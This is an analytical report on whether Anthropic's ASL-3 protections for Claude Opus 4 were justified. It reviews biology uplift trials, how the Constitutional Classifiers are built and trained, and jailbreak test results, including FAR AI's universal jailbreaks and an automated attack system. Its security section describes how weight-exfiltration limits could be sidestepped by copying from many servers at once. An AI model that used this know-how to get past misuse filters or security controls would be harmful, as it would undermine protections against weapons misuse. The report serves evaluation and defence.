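RAND researchers Brent and McKelvey (2025) made a stronger claim in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, arguing that safety assessments relied too heavily on the need for tacit knowledge as a barrier to building weapons. They cited a Norwegian ultranationalist who had carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. They also reported that three models from 2024, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gave accurate guidance on recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA. If they are right, the danger existed before Opus 4, and Anthropic activated its protections too late. But their evidence about the models comes from dialogues, which can show that the advice is accurate but not that a novice could follow it.

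In October 2026, SecureBio scientists Jia, Bostock and Mak similarly wrote in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so an attacker's inexperience is weak protection.

The other objection is that an attacker would need a laboratory, which a chatbot cannot supply. Virologists whom Ho and Berg quoted said that work on synthetic viruses needs well-equipped laboratories, which are expensive and "difficult to acquire without being noticed". Ho and Berg gave two possible replies, that many people already have access to such facilities and that an attacker might not need them. Anthropic added that cheaper DNA synthesis, standard kits and easily available equipment were making materials less of an obstacle. Cheap equipment helps an attacker with or without Claude, but as materials become easier to get, lack of knowledge becomes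 a larger share of what still stops people, and a model can reduce that lack.

Both objections were well known in May 2025. They were good reasons to think that a novice using Opus 4 would probably fail, but neither provided a measurement that Anthropic could have used to rule out the capability.

### Novices at the bench

Two groups of researchers have since published randomised laboratory studies. The smaller is *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), from Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Ten employees with no laboratory experience had about three days to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Five could use OpenAI's o1 model as well as the internet, and three of them succeeded at the first attempt. Of the five who had only the internet, one succeeded at the first attempt.

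With so few people, a gap at least that large in the model's favour would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. Staff also helped participants who got stuck. The researchers said only that their results were consistent with uplift. An earlier version of the exercise, with a model that could process video and speech, went badly. The model kept telling volunteers to press a red button on machines that had none.

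Active Site, a research non-profit, ran a much larger trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the trial, 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, were randomly assigned to two groups. One group had only the internet, and the other also had the leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, without the filters that block dangerous biology. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory and received goals but no instructions. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which group had produced them.

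The main measure was whether a person completed three tasks: keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Together the tasks model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI models completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% range of 0.24 to 2.62. The models may therefore have made success much less likely or more than twice as likely. With two more successes, the AI group would have had the higher rate.

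The separate tasks give a slightly more favourable picture of the models. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology* lists the success rates:

| Task | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Keeping human cells alive | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |

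None of these differences was statistically significant in the full sample, though the one for cell culture came close. Among those who attended nearly every session, the cell culture difference was significant, at 80% against 63%. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. In an unplanned analysis that pooled the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that the models raised success on a typical task 1.4-fold, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62.

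Anthropic had originally worked out its limit of 2.8 for success in the real world, not for written plans. In the laboratory, the best estimate was half that limit, and the upper end of the range was just below it. If Anthropic had had this result in May, it could have reasonably argued that Opus 4 did not give novices enough practical help to matter.

The argument would still have had gaps. Participants chose freely among many models, so the trial cannot isolate the effect of Opus 4 or compare it with Sonnet 4. Because few participants succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The organisers simplified some of the tasks and supplied the laboratory and materials, which removed obstacles that a real attacker would face. But a real attacker might also have more determination, more skill with AI, and a year instead of eight weeks. Not everyone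 used language models well after the four-hour introduction, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work.

### Why help on paper did not carry over

Studies of written and computer work from the same period suggest the opposite. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices eight sets of difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to AI models raised their accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The researchers describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). Accuracy itself rose to about three and a half times its earlier level. On SecureBio's virology test, novices with models outscored expert virologists, 28% to 22%.

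Models helped on every set except a long virology design exercise. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper for that exercise, which suggests that much of a model's value lies in finding the right source. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so the result needs some caution. Few participants used Opus 4, which came out halfway through the study.

The UK AI Security Institute got a similar result when it asked non-experts to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) says that people with AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol. The institute also reported that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. It gave no sample size or control group for that finding, so outsiders can't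 tell how much of the success was due to the model. In Active Site's trial, heavier users did no better than lighter users.

| Study | People | Kind of work | Ratio, with models to without | Case for protecting Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 pilot | 8 | Laboratory | None published; no uplift seen | Little change |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 | Laboratory | 3 (60% against 20%); no range published | Very slightly stronger |
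| Hong and colleagues | 153 | Laboratory | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | Weaker |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 | Written and computer | Odds, 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) | Stronger |
| UK AISI | Not published | Written protocol | Odds, 4.7 (2.8 to 7.9) | Stronger |

The two written studies make it very unlikely that the uplift in Anthropic's planning trial was due to chance in its small groups. They cannot show that the uplift would carry over to laboratory work, and Active Site's trial is the best evidence that most of it did not. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review, likewise calls the laboratory evidence mixed and suggests that models may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work.

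Physical skill is only part of the explanation. Participants in both of Active Site's groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which fits the idea that people learn manual techniques by watching. But AI models seemed to help most with keeping cells alive, which depends heavily on such techniques. They helped least with assembling DNA, which required exact sequences and reagents that the models often got wrong. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), an analysis of the participants' transcripts by SecureBio and RAND, confirmed that the models frequently gave incorrect advice.

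This supports Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's point that novices cannot spot bad advice. It also makes the trial less reassuring about later models, because developers can reduce wrong answers, and the same analysis found that models from 2026 were more accurate. Better models might have changed little if the novices had failed only because they lacked manual skill. So the trial weakens the claim that Opus 4 itself was dangerous more than it weakens Anthropic's case for putting the safeguards in place early.

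### How much hindsight should count

Of the studies in the table, only the 2024 pilot was available to Anthropic when it decided. The other results can help show whether Opus 4 was dangerous, but they don't make the decision unreasonable unless Anthropic should have expected them.

Before the results of Active Site's trial were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people, including biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters, to predict them. Their median forecast was that 12% of novices would complete the core tasks with the internet alone and 27% with AI models. The virologists, who knew the work best, predicted 30% and 40%, the furthest from the actual results. These forecasters had no model to sell, yet they expected the models to help more than they did. This weakens the marketing explanation, which depends on Anthropic having had reason to know that the danger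 was probably absent.

Anthropic also helped fund research that could have embarrassed it. In September 2025 it said it was co-sponsoring a larger laboratory study with the non-profit Sentinel Bio through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The Forum and Sentinel Bio both funded Active Site's trial, so this was almost certainly the study Anthropic meant.

The results changed opinions only modestly. Of the 65 forecasters who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecast covers accidents as well as attacks and includes outbreaks with no connection to AI, so it does not measure the danger from Opus 4. Still, the small change suggests that forecasters who were surprised by the trial did not dismiss the risk.

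Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial, agreed with Anthropic about building safeguards early. Writing for METR (2026), he argued that companies should build them before a trial shows that they need them, and he distinguished when companies should start building safeguards from when those safeguards must work reliably.

Another part of his argument gives some support to a more relaxed policy. A company that keeps control of its model can tighten safeguards after a bad trial result, and Righetti thought a few months of higher risk might be tolerable if misuse was unlikely. Anthropic could have used this argument to defend releasing Opus 4 under ASL-2 while it waited for the trial. But its policy did not allow such a release, and the argument does not apply if the weights are stolen.

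### The study that would settle it

A decisive study would take novices who start without a laboratory, give half of them Opus 4 without safeguards and training in how to use it well, and count how many in each group had made a usable weapon after a year. Nobody can run such a study. It would be dangerous, and *Bio hazards* reports that making the components of a biological weapon to demonstrate uplift would probably violate the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons. A Microsoft team that used computers to test whether altered DNA sequences could get past screening did not make any of the sequences, after being warned that others might see doing so as weapons development.

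Researchers can use a harmless virus instead and have novices complete the whole process, including finding materials and setting up the laboratory. Such a trial would address the objections about both infrastructure and skill. If 6.6% of people succeed without a model, as in Active Site's trial, a standard calculation shows that it would need about 250 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. That is more than three times as many as Active Site had.

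An easier task would need fewer people, but it would be less like making a weapon. Romero-Severson and colleagues instead recommend a task that almost nobody can complete without AI, since otherwise a model has little room to help. Active Site's core tasks came close to that, and the low success rates are why its main result is so imprecise. The Los Alamos researchers would accept the imprecision and rely on detailed observation instead of statistical tests. That is a sensible way to learn how models help people, but a company could not use it to determine whether uplift is above or below 2.8.

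Time is a bigger obstacle to such trials than money. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, less than the $2.9 million Righetti gives for LAB-Bench, but it took four people more than a year, and developers released four new frontier models during it. Companies usually have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Righetti therefore proposes running a trial about every six months to check whether the quicker tests in between can be trusted.

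Active Site planned a follow-up for later in 2026, and its researchers are especially interested in people already skilled at using AI. Forecasters expected 7% of novices with models to complete the core tasks in a repeat that year, and 11% by 2030. A higher figure would be stronger evidence about the newer models than about Opus 4. Researchers would have to give one group Opus 4 alone to learn whether it had crossed the threshold, and few funders have a reason to pay for such a study now that stronger models are available.

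## How the misuse filters worked and how well they held

The novices in Active Site's trial used models without the filters that block dangerous biology. A real attacker who wanted help from Opus 4 would have had to get past those filters. How much protection the filters gave depends on what kind of attacker Anthropic designed them to stop and how often people got past them.

### The attacker Anthropic expected

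Anthropic had in mind a novice who would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. It based this picture on discussions with Deloitte, SecureBio and experts at a workshop that the Frontier Model Forum organised. The discussions suggested that a weapons project has many difficult steps, any of which can fail.

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, the Anthropic paper that introduced the filters, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) argued that a model helps such a novice significantly only if it gives reliable, specific and detailed answers to the vast majority of the questions that come up. The answers must be reliable because a novice cannot check them.

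A universal jailbreak meets all these conditions because it effectively removes a model's safeguards. An attacker whose trick works on only one question has to find another for the next. Anthropic therefore focused on jailbreaks that work across a whole subject and leave the model's abilities mostly intact. In May 2025, anyone could find such jailbreaks online for most AI models.

Sharma and colleagues illustrated the point with a project of N steps. Their most successful tester had obtained fully detailed answers to six questions out of ten, so they assumed a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step. If the attacker needs one at every step, the chance of getting them all is

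0.6^N

This is about 8% for five steps, 0.6% for ten and 0.004% for twenty. The researchers offered their model only as an illustration, and it assumes the steps are independent. An attacker who can rephrase a question and try again will do better. A universal jailbreak removes that independence, because what works on one question works on the next.

Anthropic also used this picture of the attacker to decide what to leave out. It excluded single well-known facts, jailbreaks that are not universal, and short bursts of help, in which someone gets a good plan from the model in one sitting and carries it out alone over the following months. Anthropic was unsure how likely this last case was, but thought that a person with months to spend would gain far more from continuing advice. Excluding short bursts of help is in slight tension with Anthropic's own planning trial, where people with Opus 4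 wrote much better plans in just two days.

Anthropic said it started with biological weapons because of the potential consequences. Its *Risk Report* (February 2026) adds that access to materials limits nuclear and radiological weapons more than knowledge does, and that chemical attacks would probably have to happen many times to reach a catastrophic scale, which would give others a chance to detect them.

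Zvi Mowshowitz found the emphasis on universal jailbreaks odd. He asked how Anthropic would stop the many steps of something worse if it could not stop the model from revealing one dangerous formula. The best answer he could find was that each step would be somewhat unreliable, need its own workaround and carry some risk of detection, so a long project would probably fail or get caught. He worried that these distinctions were "not fully real", but thought the approach would probably work for now.

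### How Anthropic builds the filters

The filters, called Constitutional Classifiers, are separate language models that check a conversation and can cut it off. They leave Opus 4 itself unchanged.

Anthropic starts with a written set of rules, the "constitution". For the production filters, it sorted uses of its models into those it prohibits, those that may be legitimate but are relevant to the threat, and those that are clearly fine. The rules need to describe both permitted and forbidden content, or the filters would block too much. Anthropic's blog post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives the example of rules that allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

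A helpful-only model then writes example questions and answers for each category. The engineers create more examples by translating these, rewording them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also prompt a model to invent new attacks, and add harmless questions from a contractor.

Finally, the engineers fine-tune two language models on this material. One checks everything the user sends, and the other checks the answer while Opus 4 writes it. After every token (a word or part of a word), the second model estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a set limit, the answer stops.

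To train the output filter, Sharma and colleagues minimised a combined penalty over each example answer:

L = λ × L(next token) + Σ BCE(y, p(t)), summed over t = 1 to T

T is the length of the answer in tokens, and y is its label, 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. p(t) is the filter's estimate of y after t tokens. BCE (binary cross-entropy) is a penalty that grows as the estimate moves away from the correct label. The sum includes every position, so recognising a harmful answer early lowers the total penalty. The first term is the usual penalty for predicting the next token badly, and λ sets how much that term counts. Over the course of training, the researchers gradually replace each estimate with the highest one up to that point in the answer. This matches real use, since the system cannot take back a decision to stop.

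The researchers measured how much each protection contributed by replaying a sample of their testers' attacks. The attacks succeeded about 16% of the time against a helpful-only model and 14% against a model with ordinary refusal training. Adding the input filter reduced the rate to 2%, and adding both filters reduced it to 0.5%. The rate against the helpful-only model was low, probably because the testers had changed their questions so much that even an unguarded model often failed to give the forbidden information. Refusal training, Sonnet 4's main protection, made little difference against attackers this skilled.

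### The layers behind the filters

Anthropic expected some people to get past the filters, so it planned to detect this quickly and repair the damage. Slower, more powerful classifiers would review past traffic for signs of jailbreaks and show which attacks were working, though they could not block answers. Outside firms would watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and for credentials stolen from the vetted customers whom Anthropic exempts from the filters.

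Anthropic's bug bounty paid between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, depending on how many questions it got the model to answer and how good the answers were. Anthropic calculated that a skilled tester who took 50 hours to find a jailbreak that earned the top reward would make $520 an hour. By February 2026, it had raised the top reward to $45,000, and more than 100 people a month were taking part.

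Once Anthropic knows of a jailbreak, a language model can write many variations on it, and engineers retrain the filter to block them. Anthropic thought that such adjustments would often take one to ten days, but that fixing a basic flaw exposed by an attack might take weeks or months.

It tested retraining with about 16,000 prompts from earlier attacks, split by date into two halves. Training the filter on variations of the earlier half cut the success rate of the later half from 11% to 0.53%. Making the new filter took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it another hour or two, though deployment could add days. The new filter also blocked somewhat more legitimate biology questions.

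Dividing the attacks by date was sensible, because a real defender also has only past attacks to learn from. But both halves came from the same testing programme, so the later attacks probably resembled the earlier ones more than a new attacker's would. Anthropic conceded that some future attacks would get around this defence entirely.

### What the tests showed before the release

| Test | What Anthropic tested | Result |
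|---|---|---|
| Invited testers | Prototype filters for CBRN topics | None of 183 active testers answered all ten questions |
| Public challenge | Later research filters for chemical weapons | 4 people answered all eight questions |
| Replay of earlier attacks | Release candidate | Blocked 98.3% (previous system: 93.1%) |
| Known jailbreak methods applied to 25 biology questions | Release candidate | Blocked 99.7% |
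| Planning trial with 24 novices | One jailbreak of a safeguarded model | No better than internet search |

The invited testers spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the prototype, with a 90% range of 3,242 to 7,417. They submitted 113 reports, none of which showed the prototype answering all ten questions in even half the detail an unguarded model would give. The prototype held up well, but it also refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, which was too much for a product Anthropic could sell.

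The public challenge in February 2025 used a more practical version of the filters. Of the 339 people who got past the first question, four got past all eight. Anthropic estimated that each of the four needed at least 33 hours, with an average of 50. It judged that only one had a universal jailbreak and that another was borderline.

Four of the 339 participants cleared all eight questions, all in the last two days of the seven-day challenge, which suggests that a longer challenge would have produced more successes. A low success rate offers limited reassurance, because one successful person can publish a jailbreak for everyone else to use.

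The participants had help that a criminal would lack. They got feedback from an automatic grader on whether an answer was detailed enough, and the sixth question took at least 40 rounds of this feedback. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, whereas it would normally try to fix weaknesses as people found them.

Anthropic argued that even successful jailbreaks made the model less useful. It scored answers by how many important details they contained. Across the eight questions, the jailbroken answers earned 69% of the points a helpful-only model earned. Anthropic wrote that the helpful-only model scored "consistently much higher", but on one question the jailbroken answers scored 4.8 points and the helpful-only model scored 4.4. As Anthropic acknowledged, the participants moved on as soon as they reached the passing mark, so they might have got more detail if they had kept going.

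The replay tests used release candidates, the versions closest to what Anthropic deployed. On a set of attacks that had drawn detailed answers in an earlier bounty, the share that got through fell from 6.9% with the previous system to 1.7%. This is a real improvement against old attacks but weaker evidence about new ones, because people facing a better filter will look for attacks it was not trained on. The 99.7% figure is also weaker evidence about new attacks, since Anthropic trains its filters on known styles of jailbreak.

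Anthropic also checked whether the filters covered the right subjects. The filters blocked either the prompt or its answer for every prompt in an internal trial about planning an attack, 72.3% of prompts in SecureBio's virology test and 64.6% in WMDP. Anthropic did not expect to block everything in the virology test or WMDP, because their designers had left out the most hazardous material.

The trial with 24 novices comes closest to measuring how much a jailbreak helps an attacker. The participants had STEM backgrounds but no experience in biology, and spent up to 16 hours writing a plan to acquire an infectious virus. Eight had only internet search, eight had a helpful-only model, and eight had a safeguarded model with a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak for them. The group with the jailbreak tool did about as well as the group with only internet search, and the group with the helpful-only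 model did significantly better than both.

The trial's groups of eight were too small to rule out a moderate benefit from the jailbreak. Technical problems also disrupted the jailbreak group, so Anthropic gave it an extra day. The trial covered only one jailbreak, and Anthropic warned against generalising from it.

The largest gap in the evidence is that participants in the two big human tests did not attack the filters that Anthropic deployed. The production filters were smaller than the tested ones, were designed to produce fewer false positives and covered a different subject. The first two changes probably made them weaker, as Sharma and colleagues had found that larger classifiers were consistently more robust. The results also depended heavily on the choice of questions. In the invited programme, more than 30 reports included an answer to the easiest question, but only four included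 an answer to the hardest.

The pre-launch bounty on Claude 3.7 Sonnet used the new filters. The bounty and other testing found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, and Anthropic said it had effective fixes for them. Anthropic did not report testing hours or success rates, so the human testing most relevant to Opus 4 is the least precisely reported.

### What FAR AI's result showed

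Soon after the release, testers at FAR AI, an AI safety research non-profit, reported finding a universal jailbreak in six hours. This looked like a serious failure compared with the 50 hours in the public challenge.

But the test concerned a chemical weapon, and Anthropic's measures at first covered only biological weapons. A commenter on Mowshowitz's post quoted the footnote in Anthropic's announcement setting out this limit, and a member of the testing team later acknowledged in an online discussion that they had missed it. The testers therefore did not break a defence that Anthropic claimed to have, but their six-hour result showed how quickly experts could get what they wanted from Opus 4 on a type of weapon that the CBRN-3 threshold includes and the filters did not cover.

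The team member added that they had later got past the biological filters as well, using a general method that took about 40 person-hours to develop. They reported it, and Anthropic fixed it. This second result is more important than the first, though it received much less attention. The 40 hours is close to the average from the public challenge, so the deployed filters may have been about as hard to break as the research version. But the evidence comes from only one team and one method, and it doesn't show how much the jailbreak degraded the answers or whether a novice could have used them.

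Participants in the discussion disagreed about whether 40 hours is a lot. One estimated that experts could jailbreak almost any model in about ten hours, and argued that this would hardly inconvenience someone serious about building a biological weapon. Others replied that an attacker has to send many suspicious messages while searching for a jailbreak, which makes detection easier, and that the attacker may not be able to tell a correct answer from a plausible wrong one.

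The point about wrong answers is strong, because models often misled Active Site's novices even without a jailbreak. The point about detection is weaker than it was in May 2025. By February 2026 Anthropic had given less priority to reviewing past traffic with offline classifiers, because it had not found the results useful enough to act on.

### How Anthropic read "robust to persistent attempts"

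A skilled team can break the filters in a working week. Whether they are still good enough depends on what Anthropic had promised. The ASL-3 Deployment Standard requires measures that make the company "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" a dangerous capability. Anthropic read this as requiring significant obstacles on the most likely paths to harm, but acknowledged that someone could read it more strictly, as a promise to guard against every path or stop every attempt.

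Anthropic had two main arguments for the looser reading. First, the standard also calls for monitoring and quick repairs, which would make little sense if it allowed no breaches. Second, when Anthropic wrote the standard, almost anyone could use a universal jailbreak, so it understood the aim as ending that widespread access.

These are good arguments against demanding perfection, but they do not show that "significant obstacles" are enough. Some of the standard's seven criteria are stricter than that. Testing must show that attackers with realistic resources are "highly unlikely to be able to consistently elicit" information that greatly increases their ability to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic must also find and fix breaches fast enough to keep the system from meaningfully increasing that ability.

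The evidence from May 2025 supports a judgment of "highly unlikely" for a novice who has to break the filters alone, but it is much less convincing for a novice who knows a skilled jailbreaker. The standard does not specify which of the two counts as realistic. According to a footnote, the pass mark for testing will depend on other factors, such as how well Anthropic monitors for jailbreaks and how fast it responds.

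This somewhat supports the easy-call explanation, because Anthropic chose an interpretation that its system could satisfy and then judged the result itself. There is less support for the idea that the filters were mainly for show, because Anthropic paid four people $55,000 for beating an earlier version in public and then published their results.

### One day in five to ten

Anthropic forecast that an effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would exist on at most one day in every five to ten. It based this forecast on how hard such jailbreaks were to find, how likely it was to notice them and how quickly it expected to fix them. It also thought that few people would look for them, because the filters blocked little that ordinary users wanted.

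The forecast combines two quantities:

share of days exposed = jailbreaks per year × days each one lasts ÷ 365

Between one day in ten and one day in five is 37 to 73 days a year. If each public jailbreak lasts ten days, Anthropic could tolerate roughly four to seven a year. If each lasts a month, it could tolerate only one or two.

Even if the forecast is correct, an attacker would have a working jailbreak on 10 to 20 days of a 100-day project, and could ask dozens of questions on any one of them. The protection therefore depends on the attacker needing advice as soon as something goes wrong, rather than being able to save questions for a day when a jailbreak works.

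In February 2026 Anthropic reported that it had not learned of any publicly known universal jailbreak since the launch, which was a better result than forecast. It had also found none in private forums through its threat intelligence work, though it acknowledged that its contractors might not have gained access to the right ones.

The filters' record in private testing was worse. Paid testers had found jailbreaks that took longer to fix than Anthropic had hoped, and it was still working on the latest. It did not say how many jailbreaks they had found or how long the fixes took. Anthropic had also come to think it more likely that an attacker would find a jailbreak on their own. It called this "unlikely" in May 2025 but "plausible" by February, while noting that extensive testing had turned up only a limited number.

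### What record of breaches would settle it

Later tests are encouraging, but they cover newer filters and mostly newer models. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), another Anthropic paper, reports that in more than 1,700 hours of attacks on a redesigned system, no attack drew answers to all eight target questions in detail comparable to an undefended model's. In July 2026 FAR AI estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, with no universal jailbreak found below an estimated $14,000. The estimates for the strongest and weakest of the four models differed by more than a hundredfold.

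Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, however, reports a result from October 2026. The company compared an automated attack system with its human bounty hunters, using eight questions and three generations of production filters for biological weapons. The system beat the best human attempt in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied in the other. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks to months. Anthropic can use such a system to find weaknesses sooner, but the result also means that years of human testing may have underestimated what a well-equipped attacker could do. Anthropic also wrote in the roadmap that it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers".

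In the longest known lapse, which involved no jailbreak, the biological filters did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms Anthropic uses to collect human feedback on its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic fixed the problem and found no evidence of misuse, but acknowledged concern that similar gaps could exist elsewhere, as a report carried by the trading platform Webull noted.

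Only contractors were involved, so this was not a publicly available jailbreak. But Anthropic had written in May 2025 that it would treat any period when its output filters failed and harmful questions got answers as similar to, and worse than, a period with a universal jailbreak. It had expected such periods to be rare. It had also promised to test whether the safeguards worked consistently across its products, and it missed this gap for eleven months.

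Known attempts at misuse differ somewhat from those of the attacker Anthropic had planned for. In September 2026, Anthropic (2026) described operations it had disrupted since the previous December, including some in biology. McPhillips reported in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* that the five biological cases involved users who got around regional restrictions and disguised the purpose of their research. In its original analysis, Anthropic had listed innocent-looking questions as a possible route to harm but considered them unlikely to work because the filters were designed to catch them. The cases show that people try this approach, but not how often it succeeds, because Anthropic can describe only the attempts it noticed.

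To judge whether Anthropic met the standard for Opus 4, outsiders would need a log of every effective jailbreak of the biological filters since May 2025. For each one, the log would have to show when someone found it, how many hours that took, when it was fixed, and whether anyone else knew about it in the meantime, along with how many of a fixed set of questions the model answered and how much detail the answers kept. The log would also have to cover lapses like the one on the feedback platforms.

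Anthropic would have met even a fairly strict reading of the standard if effective jailbreaks, including private ones, were available on fewer than one day in ten, and novices using the best of them did no better than novices with internet search. A jailbreak that preserved most of the model's ability and kept working for weeks would be strong evidence that Anthropic had not met the standard. Evidence that a real user had received sustained help with a weapon through a jailbreak would show that the standard had failed.

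Anthropic presumably has most of this information. Publishing all of it could help attackers, but an independent auditor could examine the log and release only the totals. The auditor would also need an agreed way to rate how serious each jailbreak was. Anthropic published an early draft of a severity scale when it made Claude Fable 5 available again in 2026, alongside details of that model's cybersecurity filters.

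## How the model weights were protected against theft

The filters on Opus 4 are separate from the model and run only on machines that Anthropic or its partners control, so a thief who copied the weights could run the model without the filters. Anthropic could not see the thief's questions, close the thief's account or retrain a filter after a jailbreak. The effects of refusal training would remain because they are stored in the weights, but Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that fine-tuning can probably remove such protection easily.

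A stolen copy would also be useful to the novice Anthropic had in mind, who needs help over a long period. Anthropic wrote that theft would give such a person "persistent and unfettered access". A lone novice would struggle to pay for hardware that can run a model of this size, but a thief could publish the weights for anyone with suitable machines to use.

### Which thieves the standard covers

The ASL-3 Security Standard requires Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Anthropic lists in the policy which attackers it means. On 22 May 2025 the list looked like this:

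| Attacker | Covered? |
|---|---|
| Hacktivists, criminal hacking groups, organised cybercrime | Yes |
| Terrorist organisations | Yes |
| Corporate espionage teams | Yes |
| Employees with no access to systems that process the weights | Yes |
| State programmes that use broad, untargeted methods | Yes |
| Employees who have such access or can request it | No |
| Employees working for a foreign state | No |
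| State programmes that specifically target Anthropic | No |
| About ten non-state groups with state-level resources, able to build new attacks on unknown software flaws | No |

Anthropic left targeted state attacks and the strongest non-state groups out of scope because it expected further testing to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. A country with its own weapons scientists has little use for a model that is mainly helpful to beginners. But this reasoning relies on Anthropic's finding that Opus 4 was far from the CBRN-4 threshold, and Anthropic published little evidence for that finding. The reasoning also doesn't address the possibility of a state passing the weights on or losing them to someone else.

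### The main controls

Anthropic considered how attackers might break in through employees' devices, the software and suppliers it depends on, its offices, and its cloud systems. An attacker who got in would then have to gain wider access and copy the weights out. The company added more than 100 controls against these attacks and described four of them in some detail.

Staff computers run only programs on an approved list, which is the first obstacle to theft. This blocks malware that an employee installs by accident, for instance by opening an infected file. Anthropic claimed only that the list and monitoring software together stop "less sophisticated malware". The list alone would not stop an attacker who had stolen an employee's login and used approved programs.

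An attacker might instead try to slip malicious code into Anthropic's own systems. For the code most important to protecting the weights, Anthropic requires each change to carry a cryptographic signature showing who made it, and some changes need extra reviews. It also assigns critical parts of the code to particular teams. To save time, Anthropic uses Claude to help review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files.

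The control closest to the weights is two-party approval. An employee who needs access must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's authorisation at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. A criminal who has taken over one employee's account therefore still needs a colleague's approval. The control is weaker if two people conspire or if the second person approves requests without thinking, and Anthropic has published nothing on how often approvers refuse.

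In its October 2024 outline, Anthropic had also planned to give researchers tools that work without direct access to the weights, to sweep its offices for surveillance devices, and to plant fake model weights as bait for intruders. The May 2025 report confirms that the company was using decoys of some kind.

### Limits on outbound data

The fourth control limits how fast data can leave the secure systems where the weights are stored. It takes advantage of the fact that the weights are very large, while the text a model writes is small. The time a thief needs is

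time to copy = size of the weights ÷ outbound rate

Anthropic does not publish the size of its models, so suppose the weights take up one terabyte, or a million megabytes. A thief copying them at 100 megabytes a second would need about 2.8 hours. At 1 megabyte a second, it would take about 11.6 days.

| Outbound limit | Time to copy 1 terabyte | Time if compression halves the size |
|---|---|---|
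| 100 megabytes a second | 2.8 hours | 1.4 hours |
| 10 megabytes a second | 28 hours | 14 hours |
| 1 megabyte a second | 11.6 days | 5.8 days |

A limit on transfer speed prevents theft only if someone notices the unusual traffic and blocks it before the copy is complete. The limit must therefore be lower than the size of the weights divided by the time needed to detect and block the transfer. For a one-terabyte model, that means below about 11.6 megabytes a second if the security team needs a day, or about 1.7 if it needs a week.

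Such limits need not slow the service for customers. A token of English text takes up roughly four bytes, so 1 megabyte a second is enough for about 250,000 tokens a second, probably far more than one server produces. But a company with many customers runs many servers, and a thief who could copy a different part of the weights from each of 100 servers, at 1 megabyte a second each, would again need only 2.8 hours. The limit therefore has to apply to the combined output of all the servers, or the monitoring has to detect copying that is spread across them.

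Anthropic called its limits on how fast data could leave its systems "preliminary" and considered them more experimental than its other controls. It expected the limits to become low enough "over time" that even an attacker deep inside its systems would find it very difficult to copy the weights undetected. This was still a goal in May 2025, but Anthropic reported that setting the limits had already forced it to find out what data was leaving and why. It thought it might eventually have to keep the weights on networks with no outside connection.

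### Staffing and audits

In its policy, Anthropic expected ASL-3 security to require roughly 5–10% of employees to work on security or closely related jobs. It reported 5.2% and considered the commitment fulfilled. If the company had grown by just over 4% without adding anyone to these jobs, the share would have fallen below 5%. The figure depends on which jobs count as "security-adjacent", a term Anthropic did not define. Headcount is also weak evidence of whether the controls work.

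Anthropic had several outside certifications, including SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001, which are widely used information security standards. The certifications required audits, but they apply to many kinds of companies and were not designed to test whether a criminal group could steal a large model's weights. Outside auditors had also examined the initial design of the ASL-3 controls. Anthropic said they suggested important improvements, but it did not publish the suggestions.

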